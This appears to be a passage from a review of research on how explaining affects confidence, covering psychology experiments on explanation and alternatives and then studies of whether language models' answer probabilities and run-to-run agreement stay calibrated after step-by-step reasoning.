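If explaining makes people more sure by keeping them from thinking of alternatives, prompting them to consider an alternative should undo the effect. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this on two biases: reading new evidence on a social issue as support for what one already believes, and testing an impression of someone's personality by looking mainly for signs that fit it. They told some people to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility hard to miss. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

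That comparison suggests that contradicting reasons are more than a hint to be less sure. An instruction to be unbiased is a more obvious hint, so it should have worked at least as well if people were merely trying to please the experimenter.

The same remedy works on *anchoring*, the influence of a previously mentioned number on later estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that when experts listed arguments against such a number, it influenced their estimates less. Like Lord and colleagues, they measured bias but not calibration.

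### What a second explanation does

Most of these experiments used questions with two possible outcomes, so people explained one outcome and then its opposite. Hirt and Markman pointed out that at least three different processes would produce the same balanced answer:

- People might *split the difference*. They have arguments for both outcomes in mind and settle halfway between them.
- They might be *confused*. Having argued both ways, they no longer know what to think and mark the middle of the scale.
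- They might *simulate* the event again. Finding that a second outcome is also easy to explain, they realise that the event is less predictable than they had thought. They then run through further possibilities, including some that nobody has asked them about, and favour whichever comes most easily.

With more than two possible outcomes, these processes predict different answers. Hirt and Markman's first study borrowed the firefighter example. The 307 students in the analysis read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had made two risky and two cautious choices, so the records showed no relationship between risk-taking and success, but a student could find support in them for any view. Some students explained why one possibility might be true (a positive relationship, a negative one or none), while others explained two of these possibilities in turn. All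 the students then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

A single explanation had the usual effect. The average rating was 5.87 after explaining a negative relationship, 8.10 after explaining why there might be none, and 10.12 after explaining a positive one. Students who did arithmetic instead gave 8.24. Averaging these ratings in pairs shows what splitting the difference would look like:

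| Relationships explained | Halfway between the single ratings | Middle of the scale | Actual ratings, by order of explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative and none | 6.99 | 7 | 8.24 and 8.46 |
| Negative and positive | 8.00 | 7 | 8.93 and 8.69 |
| Positive and none | 9.11 | 7 | 8.57 and 8.38 |

The actual ratings differed from the middle of the scale, but did not differ reliably from each other or from the 8.24 of the students who explained nothing. The row for explaining opposites also shows why earlier experiments could not settle the matter, since halfway between two opposites is close to where people started.

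The students' comments were also evidence against confusion. Students who had given two explanations were as confident in their ratings as everyone else, and hedged about as often when justifying them (27%, compared with 23% of those who had given one explanation). They mentioned 1.58 possible relationships on average, compared with 1.29 after one explanation and 1.55 after none. They were also as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had.

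Hirt and Markman call the answers after two explanations "debiased", but the answers only returned to where they would have been without any explaining. The arithmetic group estimated a correlation of 0.32 between risk-taking and success, from records in which it was zero. After two explanations, the estimates were between 0.26 and 0.33. The students may have been drawing on a general belief that firefighters have to take risks, which could well be true. In any case, a second explanation did not bring their estimates closer to the data.

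### Two versions of the same outcome

A second explanation might also work by bringing facts on the other side back to mind. Hirt and Markman tested this in their second study, in which 548 students read about an upcoming football game between two fictional high schools, Norwood and Medway. The students then explained one or two of four results: a close or a convincing win for either team. Some explained two wins by the same team, which was meant to leave them remembering more facts in that team's favour than in the other's. Afterwards, everyone predicted the result and wrote down whatever they could recall of the passage, marking which team each fact favoured.

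The researchers measured the slant of each person's memory as the share of recalled facts that favoured Medway:

$$\text{recall bias} = \frac{\text{facts for Medway}}{\text{facts for Medway} + \text{facts for Norwood}}.$$

This share was 0.62 for students who explained nothing, 0.71 for those who explained a convincing Medway win and 0.53 for those who explained a convincing Norwood win. Explaining two wins by the same team also shifted the share in that team's favour, to 0.69 for Medway and 0.56 for Norwood.

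The results for predictions were different. Hirt and Markman expressed predictions in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring Medway. Explaining only a convincing Medway win moved the average prediction to 0.40, and explaining only a convincing Norwood win moved it to −0.58. When students explained both possible wins by the same team, the averages were 0.10 for Medway and −0.01 for Norwood, similar to those in the groups that explained a win for each side. In the groups that explained two wins by the same team, the slant of a student's memory no longer predicted their forecast. The average correlation was −0.11, compared with 0.36 among students who explained only one win.

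The availability account doesn't easily explain this finding, because the arguments for one team were still the easiest to recall. Koehler's account fits better, because the students had stopped assuming that a particular result was true, even though they had replaced that assumption with a similar one.

The Medway evidence is weaker than it first appears, though. Students who had explained only a *close* Medway win averaged 0.12, almost the same as those who had explained both Medway wins, so the second group may just have scaled back the convincing win. That can't explain the Norwood results, where the close win alone gave −0.25 and both wins gave −0.01. In any case, a prediction that hardly moves is weaker evidence than one that shifts, and Hirt and Markman accepted that the first two studies mainly ruled out rival explanations. They still had to show that people were thinking about outcomes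 nobody had mentioned.

### Why the alternative must be plausible

In the third study, 115 baseball fans recruited in May and June 1993 received scouting reports on the seven teams in one division of the National League. Some explained how the Montreal Expos, a strong contender, might finish first. Others did that and then explained how a second team might finish first. Some of these fans were assigned a reasonable candidate, the St. Louis Cardinals or the Chicago Cubs, some chose the second team themselves, and the rest had to make a case for the Florida Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to win.

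| Teams explained | Chance that the Expos finish first | Confidence in that prediction (0–13) | Predicted finish of the Phillies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 8.06 | 2.60 |
| Expos | 69% | 9.53 | 3.16 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% | 7.76 | 2.00 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% | 7.98 | 1.95 |
| Expos, then own choice | 45% | 7.45 | 2.00 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% | 9.24 | 3.26 |

Explaining why the Expos might win raised people's estimates of the team's chance by 23 points, and also explaining why a plausible rival might win removed most or all of that increase. Explaining why the Marlins might win had no reliable effect. Across the four groups that explained two teams, people who found the second team less plausible tended to give the Expos a higher chance (r = 0.43).

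The best evidence for simulation is in the last column. The Philadelphia Phillies were leading the division at the time, and no one in the Cardinals or Cubs groups had to explain a Phillies win. Yet these fans ranked the Phillies more than a place higher than fans who had explained only the Expos did, while not significantly raising the team they had just explained. Making a case for one believable rival seems to have reminded them that the race was open and led them to think of the most obvious contender.

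On this account, considering the Marlins didn't reduce overconfidence because people struggled to explain how the Marlins could win. A fan who finds little to say for the only rival suggested may conclude that the Expos have no serious competition. The choice of alternative therefore matters to anyone using this method to curb overconfidence, because one that is easy to dismiss leaves the original belief unchanged.

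Explaining also swayed knowledgeable fans somewhat less. Among fans who explained only the Expos, those who scored higher on a baseball quiz rated the team's chances lower (r = −0.41).

The Phillies won the division, but one season can't show whether 46% was a reasonable estimate for the Expos. It does look high, because the fans who gave it had ranked the Phillies about level with the Expos and considered four other teams fairly plausible.

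### When alternatives don't help

Asking for more alternatives can make people more sure. In 2002 Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker told people how a historical conflict had ended and asked them to list either two or ten other ways it could have ended. Those who had to list ten came away more convinced that the real outcome had been likely all along. Ten are hard to find, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the conflict could hardly have ended differently. Koriat similarly found that people who had to list four supporting reasons were less confident than people who listed one. In both cases, people seem to have been influenced more by how hard the search was than by what they found.

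The order in which people consider reasons may also matter. In a 1984 experiment by Hoch, people listed reasons why a future event might happen and reasons why it might not, and the side they thought about first had more influence on their judgment. Hirt and Markman found no effect of order in their first two studies, so the effect may depend on the task.

*Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, 2006) found that students greatly overestimated how often one word brings another to mind. Thirty students saw pairs of Hebrew words. For each pair, they estimated what percentage of people would say the second word if given the first and asked to respond with whatever came to mind. Their estimates averaged 49.6%, while the true average, taken from published tables of word associations, was 9.4%.

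| Type of word pair | People who really give the second word | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0% | 8% |
| Weakly associated | 4% | 62% |
| Strongly associated | 24% | 79% |

The students' estimates distinguished the three types of pair to some extent but were badly calibrated. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork think the second word draws attention to the aspects of the first word that fit it, so each response looks natural when someone considers it, and the many other possible responses have little influence on the estimate. In later experiments in the same series, they prompted people to think of alternatives, but this did little to reduce the inflation.

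In the word experiment, just reading a possible outcome made people overestimate it fivefold, even though they explained nothing. A second explanation can cancel the effect of the first, as in Hirt and Markman's studies, but if people's estimates before explaining are already this far off, cancelling that effect only returns them to a bad estimate.

### Explaining to other people

Most explanations outside the laboratory have an audience. In *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality* (1995), Heath and Gonzalez had people predict the results of sports events, discuss their predictions with someone else and then make a final choice alone. The discussions made people more confident but no more accurate, and did not improve their calibration or discrimination.

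Heath and Gonzalez proposed that talking to others makes people surer of a choice because it forces them to build a case for it. They saw little sign that the conversations worked by supplying information, which should sometimes lower a person's confidence. In a further study, people who built a case without talking to anyone also gained confidence. The sports predictions are valuable evidence because the researchers could check them against the games' results and see that accuracy had not risen with confidence.

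Expecting to justify their views can instead make people's confidence more appropriate, if they expect it before they see the evidence. In 1987 Tetlock and Kim showed people some of a stranger's answers to a personality test, then asked them to predict the other answers and say how confident they were in each prediction. Some people learned before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their views, some learned afterwards, and some never had to. Those who knew beforehand formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had more appropriate confidence than either of the other groups.

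Timing may explain why the two studies disagree. People who expect questions can read the evidence with possible objections in mind. If they are asked for reasons only after they have read it and formed a view, the request comes too late to change how they read the evidence, and they can only defend what they already think. In Heath and Gonzalez's experiments, people made a choice before explaining it to anyone. However, one personality test is a narrow basis for a general rule, and the two studies differed in much more than timing.

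Expecting questions may also just make people try harder. Hirt and Markman left open whether their second explanation worked by showing people how to think about alternatives or by motivating them to do so. They cite a 1991 review by Arkes, which found that rewards for accuracy don't improve judgment. But they also cite a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people stopped interpreting new evidence to fit their opinions when they expected to justify their judgments to others and to be compared with a panel of experts.

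### Explaining how things work

So far, explaining has mostly made people surer of what they explained, but Rozenblit and Keil reported the reverse in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's account. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings.

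Rozenblit and Keil named the original overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Researchers preregister a study by recording their plan before they collect data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction.

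The usual explanation for why people rate their understanding lower after explaining something is that the attempt reveals gaps in their knowledge. But *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) argues that people confuse knowing what a device does, or how to operate it, with knowing how its parts produce the result. "How does this work?" can mean either. Wording the question so that it clearly asks about the mechanism lowers people's ratings, so part of the drop after explaining may come from understanding the question better.

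Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one device can also make people less sure that they understand others. In three preregistered experiments, people rated their knowledge of six items, tried to explain one and then rated all six again. In the first experiment, with 240 people, ratings fell for the explained device and the other five. The perceived similarity of the devices made no difference. This is not what we would expect if explaining works by exposing gaps, because failing to explain a zipper doesn't expose gaps in what someone knows about helicopters.

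The second experiment added a group who copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of people who had explained a device. Just being asked twice may prompt people to reconsider, or to assume the experimenter thinks their first answer was too high. For the explained device, the difference between explaining and copying was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046 in a one-sided test; a two-sided test would have missed the usual threshold). The evidence of a difference was much stronger for the other five devices.

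In the third experiment, the items ranged from zippers and speedometers to snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China, and trying to explain one still lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the rest. People who explained speedometers or snow rated their understanding of that item slightly higher afterwards, but rated their understanding of everything else lower.

Meyers and colleagues see this spread as useful because it might make people humbler about a subject without confronting them. But lower confidence isn't necessarily more accurate. If a person's ratings fall as much for subjects they know well as for subjects they know badly, the result is like the flat 60% in the ten-answer example. The experiments can't settle whether that happened, because they only compared self-ratings with earlier self-ratings and never scored the explanations.

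### From understanding to opinions

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman had people explain step by step how a policy would produce its effects. Afterward, they reported understanding the policy less well and took more moderate positions on it. People who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. This fits the idea that trying to explain a mechanism can show people what they don't know, whereas they can easily supply reasons for an opinion from values and slogans.

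In 2021 Crawford and Ruscio published three preregistered close replications. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become more moderate. Evidently people can discover that they don't know how a policy works and still support it just as firmly. Their reasons may have little to do with how it works, such as trust in the party proposing it or a sense that it is fair.

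An earlier study by Meyers and others found a narrower effect on opinions. After failing to explain an economic issue, people moved their views further towards a consensus attributed to economists than towards one attributed to the general public. The same happened after they tried to explain how a helicopter takes off. Feeling ignorant may make people more willing to take advice from experts without making them more moderate.

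### Whether the explainer can get stuck

Explaining seems to make people less sure when the task can expose a gap in their knowledge, and more sure when it can't. A story about why a patient might later join a charity only has to be coherent. A long case history contains material for many different endings, and the writer gets no sign from the task that the story is untrue. Someone explaining a zipper has to say how the moving slider locks the teeth, and if they don't know, they have nothing to write for that step.

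The same idea fits some of the results on alternatives. Fans who could say little in favour of the Marlins stayed confident in the Expos, and people who ran out of other ways a conflict could have ended became surer that it had to end as it did. In each case, people's trouble with an explanation seems to have made them doubt whatever they were trying to explain. People who struggled to explain a device gave lower ratings to their own understanding of it, while those who struggled to support the rival to a belief ended up holding the belief more strongly. But this pattern comes from comparing separate experiments in which people rated different things. It also doesn't cover the speedometer result, where ratings fell for everything except the item people had explained.

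Getting stuck while explaining an answer is an unreliable sign that the answer is wrong. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia can easily justify it by saying that Sydney is the country's largest and most famous city, while a person who knows the capital is Canberra may have no idea why.

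## Why does a model's answer look more certain after it has reasoned?

A language model usually reaches the end of its reasoning trace, whether or not the steps are sound, while people sometimes get stuck explaining something, which can lower their confidence. After the trace, the model gives its answer a probability close to 1, so researchers who measure confidence by answer-token probability tend to find that reasoning raises it. Part of this rise is arithmetic and would occur even if the trace contained no information about whether the answer was right.

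### Ten traces

Suppose a model can write ten equally likely traces for a question with two options, A and B. Six traces end in A, and after each of them the model gives A a probability of 0.98. The other four end in B, and after each of those it gives A only 0.03. The overall chance of A is the average over all ten:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r) = 0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.03 = 0.60.$$

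Someone who runs the model once sees only one trace. After that trace, the chosen answer has a probability of 0.98 if it is A and 0.97 if it is B, so every run looks nearly certain. If A is right, the model is correct in about 60% of runs but has an average confidence of 0.976, so it is overconfident by almost 0.38.

Reasoning has not made either answer more probable on average, since A's probability over the ten runs still averages 0.60. The readings are high because the researcher reads A's probability in some runs and B's in others, and always picks the answer that the trace favours. In general,

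$$\sum_r P(r \mid x)\,\max_a P(a \mid x, r) \;\ge\; \max_a P(a \mid x),$$

with equality only if the same answer comes out on top after every trace.

A model's answer can look more certain after reasoning even when the reasoning is unbiased. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for bias by checking whether a belief held before reasoning predicts which way the belief will move. It shouldn't for a rational reasoner, whose 60% belief may rise or fall but should stay at 60% on average. The ten traces pass this test, yet each still produces a reading close to 1.

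A reading of 0.98 is a fair estimate of how likely the model is to write "A" next. It is also a fair estimate of the chance that A is *right* if reasoning traces like this one almost always lead to right answers, which may be true in easy arithmetic but isn't on hard questions.

### Near-certainty in runs that disagree

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small non-reasoning model that still wrote about 600 tokens of working per answer. The model made 64 attempts at each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, which are graduate-level science questions with four options. A single attempt was right 34% of the time.

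Bahuguna looked at runs whose answer differed from the model's most common answer to the same question. Any indecision left when the model came to write its answer letter should show in these runs, but in the typical one the model gave its letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next best option. Bahuguna had set thresholds for this result in advance and checked them on 69 questions not used in any earlier analysis.

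Answer-token probability still carried some information when Bahuguna pooled all the questions, with odds above about 22,000 to one for 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. But among runs on the *same* question, right answers were not detectably more likely than wrong ones to pass that mark (the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 2.2). The probability therefore helped a little to distinguish easier questions from harder ones, but did not detectably help to choose between runs that disagreed.

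A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight models answer each question eight times, then weighted each run's vote by confidence signals such as answer-token probability. Across 280 combinations of method, model and question set, no weighting was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

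### Step-by-step prompts against direct answers

Fu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) made the broadest comparison of answers with and without reasoning. They tested seven models, mostly from 2024, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o. None was a reasoning model. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The prompts with and without reasoning included the same example about a car's average speed, but only the step-by-step prompt showed the working.

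With the step-by-step prompt, accuracy and the average probability of the chosen option rose in every model. The probability rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning hardly changed accuracy and often lowered it, but the probability of wrong answers still rose considerably.

Fu and colleagues conclude from ECE and Brier scores that the step-by-step prompt made calibration worse, because the model more often gave a high probability to a wrong answer.

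One of the wrong answers shows how a reasoning trace can determine the final answer. The question asked which of two actions were clearly morally wrong. In the first, the narrator told a two-year-old to get out and never come back, and in the second, the narrator spent the grocery money on cannabis. The model wrote that only the second was wrong. Once those judgements are in the text, only one of the four options fits them, and a model that predicts text well will give that option a high probability. That probability doesn't reflect the error, which happened several sentences earlier.

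A model's reasoning trace doesn't always determine its answer. When asked which of four signs is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, one model described all four as symptoms but still chose the correct letter.

Fu and colleagues compare the rise to the explanation effect in people, but the resemblance is loose. The effect in people is strongest when an experimenter picks the outcome they must explain, whereas a model's trace comes before the answer and helps to select it. The ten-trace example also produces high readings without anything resembling a change of belief.

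Comparing a model's confidence when prompted with and without reasoning can't show how much of the rise comes from reading a single trace. Working through a problem is a different method from answering directly, and often a better one. If a model gives A a 40% chance when it answers directly and ends on A in 60% of its traces, then 20 points of any rise reflect a real difference between the methods. To isolate the trace's contribution, researchers need to change the trace while keeping the answer fixed.

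### Masking the answer

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They argue that answer conditioning builds up over the reasoning trace, until the answer's probability measures agreement with the trace instead of the chance of being right. In one example, a model had to measure a 2-inch length. It answered 3 both with and without reasoning, but the probability of "3" rose as the trace approached that conclusion and ended higher than it was without a trace.

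To test the idea, Welch and colleagues took finished traces, replaced every exact mention of the final answer with a blank marker, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. As a control, they blanked out the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They scored the results by the *prediction rejection ratio*, which measures discrimination by how quickly the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers first. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

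| What precedes the answer | Photo questions (OK-VQA) | Visual mathematics (MathVista) |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

These figures are for Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions where the trace mentioned the final answer. On the 3,900 photo questions, masking the answer restored nearly all the discrimination lost with reasoning. A change in accuracy can't explain the gain, because the answers were the same in all three rows with a trace.

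On mathematics, masking recovered only about a fifth of the loss. A trace can determine a number without stating it, so blanking out 48 after "12 × 4 =" hides very little. The mathematical traces were also more than three times as long, at around 170 tokens, and random masking did serious damage there, so the blanks probably disrupted the working. The experiment is strong evidence that naming the answer in short traces about photographs distorts answer-token probability. For longer mathematical reasoning, the results are consistent with answer conditioning but don't show how much of the loss conditioning causes.

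Other results from the same study support the explanation. The final answer tended to have a higher probability when the trace mentioned it more often, even among wrong answers. Trace length alone can't explain this, since longer traces went with lower probabilities. Welch and colleagues also tested the model on 200 mathematics questions by having it reason and answer several times in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in view. After one round, the probability of the next answer was close to 1, although the model wasn't becoming more accurate.

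On mathematics, the confidence of a model trained to reason lost even more of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered 80% of the MathVista questions correctly, against 64% for the ordinary version without reasoning. But the rejection ratio for its answer-token probability was 0.011, against 0.432, so ranking its answers by that probability was almost the same as ranking them at random.

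### Do wrong answers gain more?

Fu and colleagues found that confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Welch and colleagues found that it rose by nearly the same amount for both over the course of the reasoning trace. The disagreement matters because a larger rise for wrong answers would make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is worse than inflating confidence equally for all answers.

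Probabilities can't exceed 1, so right answers, which start higher, have less room to rise. This could produce the pattern that Fu and colleagues found. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of right answers from 0.90 to 0.99 and of wrong ones from 0.60 to 0.93. Wrong answers gain 0.33 and right ones only 0.09. But the odds for right answers rise elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1, while the odds for wrong answers rise about ninefold. Which group gains more therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in probabilities or odds. Fu and colleagues measured probabilities, which did bunch up near 1 with the step-by-step prompt.

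The two studies also measured different things. Fu and colleagues compared the probability of the option chosen under one prompt with that of the option chosen under the other, which could be a different option. The most probable of four options always has at least 0.25 of their combined probability, and usually much more, so the starting probability is high. Welch and colleagues measured how probable the answer at the end of the trace would have been without the trace. If the model would have chosen a different answer without it, the starting probability is low and can rise a lot, whether the final answer is right or wrong.

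Reasoning also changes which answers are wrong. It corrects some errors, and the ones that remain may be those to which the model gave the highest probability from the start. The average probability of wrong answers would then rise even if no single answer's probability did.

So the ceiling probably explains a good part of the disagreement, and the choice of answer and questions probably explains some of the rest. Comparing the odds of the same answer with and without its trace would be a better test than either study's.

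The ceiling can't explain the loss of discrimination, however. Squeezing every value towards 1 preserves their order, and the rejection ratio depends only on order. Welch and colleagues argue in part that a rise unrelated to correctness makes answer-token probability a worse guide, but an identical rise for every answer would also preserve the order. Discrimination falls only if some answers' probabilities rise more than others for reasons that have little to do with correctness. One such reason is how often the trace names the answer, and the masking experiment suggests that this matters.

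Discrimination might even reverse. Althoubi used Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing anything else, and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answer-token probability had a positive weight with reasoning off (0.129) and a negative one with it on (−0.176). Althoubi takes this as a sign that higher confidence predicts error when reasoning is on. But the formula also included agreement and response length, so the weight shows only what answer-token probability adds once those are known. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both modes.

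### Agreement after reasoning

If the trouble comes from reading one trace, reading many should help. Agreement confidence estimates the average over traces, which is 0.60 in the ten-trace example. Welch and colleagues ran each question ten times and compared the two measures by rejection ratio, again for Qwen3-VL-8B but now on all the questions:

| Task | Answer-token probability, without → with reasoning | Agreement, without → with reasoning |
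|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| University-level exam questions | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| Photo questions | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Pet breeds | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

Without reasoning, answer-token probability was the better measure on every task. That makes sense because a model that answers directly samples its answer from those probabilities, and ten sampled answers give only a rough estimate of them. With reasoning, the answers vary because the traces vary, and the answer-token probabilities from a single trace don't reflect that variation.

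Welch and colleagues tested four models with and without step-by-step prompts. In all four, the prompts made agreement better at separating right from wrong answers on the first three tasks, but worse at it when the task was naming cat and dog breeds. Reasoning offers little help in recognising a breed, and it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 79% to 76%. Perhaps different traces were based on different features of the animal, which caused disagreement that had little to do with whether the answer was right.

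After reasoning, agreement was better calibrated even on the pet images, where its ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.103 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Its ECE fell in all 16 pairings of model and task, while the ECE of answer-token probability rose in 13. Someone who looked only at ECE would miss that agreement had become less useful for finding misidentified pets.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) also found that reasoning improved the calibration of agreement, this time on text questions. The data came from a graduate course in which 53 participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step lowered the ECE of agreement from 0.30 to 0.22. Average agreement barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, while the share of correct majority answers rose from 52% to 58%. As in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment on reasons, most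 of the improvement came from better answers rather than lower confidence. The correlation between agreement and correctness also rose, from 0.26 to 0.38, but the evidence for that change was borderline.

Althoubi, by contrast, found that agreement separated right from wrong answers slightly less well with the reasoning mode on. In the 8-billion-parameter model, AUROC on a set of 500 mathematics problems was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without it. On four other sets of questions, it was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without. The larger model showed the same pattern, though the differences on individual question sets were mostly too small to be reliable.

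The two studies may conflict because they made different comparisons. Welch and colleagues compared a written trace with a bare answer. Althoubi compared responses with the reasoning mode on and off. Even with it off, responses to mathematics problems varied in length, and longer ones were more often wrong, so the models were presumably still writing out their working. If so, Althoubi compared long reasoning with short reasoning, and the main benefit to agreement may come from having any working at all.

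### Calibration over meanings

There is a theoretical reason to expect agreement among a model's replies to be calibrated, but only in certain models and for certain kinds of answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied *base models*, which have been trained only to predict the next token in large amounts of text, with no further training to follow instructions. They drew 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The share of replies in the largest group is the model's confidence in that answer. A model is *semantically calibrated* if this confidence is calibrated.

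Nobody trains base models to do this. Training lowers the model's *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the real text, averaged over many examples. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. An easy improvement is available: scale down every phrasing of that answer until together they have 60%, and scale up everything else. The part of the loss that depends on meaning then falls from

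$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696 \quad\text{to}\quad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training has already made any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

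An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answer. To make "Paris" less likely overall, the model has to start adjusting at the first token, before it has settled on a phrasing, so it needs to estimate how likely it is to answer "Paris". This is easy for a question about the capital of France. For a long mathematics problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer before doing the working, which is why the working helps. In that case, the argument for calibration no longer applies.

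The theory requires only that a model can predict which answers it is likely to give, not which one is right. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict a model's final answers from the question alone. On primary-school mathematics problems, the models and answer styles that were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

Across more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence. This was true even for mathematics, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. But when base models reasoned through mathematics problems before answering, they were poorly calibrated.

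Agreement between traces was underconfident on the primary-school problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but many individual traces went wrong, so agreement was well below 100%. In the ten-trace example, if A is right, the majority answer is right even though only 60% of the runs give it. On the same question, answer-token probability makes each run look almost certain. Reasoning can therefore make a model look overconfident when measured by answer-token probability and underconfident when measured by agreement.

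Most people use models that have had further training, and the theory gives no reason to expect those models to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often a model's answers agreed, and found that many of these models were overconfident with or without reasoning. When these models reasoned first, they were underconfident on primary-school mathematics but overconfident on competition problems.

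### When every run makes the same mistake

Averaging over traces removes the chance variation between them, but not an error they all share. If every run ends on the same wrong answer, a thousand runs are no better than ten. Agreement between runs predicts whether the answer will come up again, as in Koriat's account of human confidence. A model can be semantically calibrated and still make such errors, because semantic calibration concerns the average over many questions, and consistent mistakes can be rare enough to have little effect on that average. Nakkiran and colleagues expect semantic calibration to fail on question sets built around common misconceptions.

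Consistent mistakes aren't rare on hard questions. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on about three-quarters of the GPQA questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its answers were more consistent than those of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini but no more accurate. These runs didn't include a step-by-step instruction, so they show the limits of agreement as a sign of accuracy, not an effect of reasoning. Some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list of options.

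Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more consistent by calculating the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. Turning on the reasoning mode raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on the 500 mathematics problems. The chance also rose in all nine usable comparisons limited to problems that the model repeatedly got wrong in both modes. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the runs were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Answers that most runs agree on after reasoning can therefore be right more often overall, even though the remaining errors are harder to detect by looking for disagreement.

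Larger models may not solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 further samples all meant the same wrong thing. On science and trivia questions, inconsistent errors became much less common as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A measure based on how much the sampled answers varied detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. This failure almost follows from the definition, since no right answer can show more agreement than an error repeated in every sample. Answer-token probability did little better on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63.

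Classifiers trained to detect errors from the model's internal activations reached 0.75 to 0.86 on the same errors, so the model contains some information about its mistakes that isn't visible in its repeated answers. Adding the activations of a second model, which had read the first model's answer, raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. Tan and colleagues tried a second model because different models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Ding, however, found that the confident errors of GPT models and two smaller Claude models overlapped more than expected by chance. A second model is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, and running the first model more times can't guarantee different mistakes.

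## Is the confidence a model states more accurate after reasoning?

A model writes its stated confidence as ordinary text, so the number can reflect doubts from earlier in the trace even when the answer's own tokens have a probability close to 1. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Xiong and others asked various models how sure they were. Many overstated their certainty on a wide range of tasks, whether or not they were right, and step-by-step prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. However, these were not reasoning models, which check their work as they go and so might state their confidence more accurately.

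### Six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

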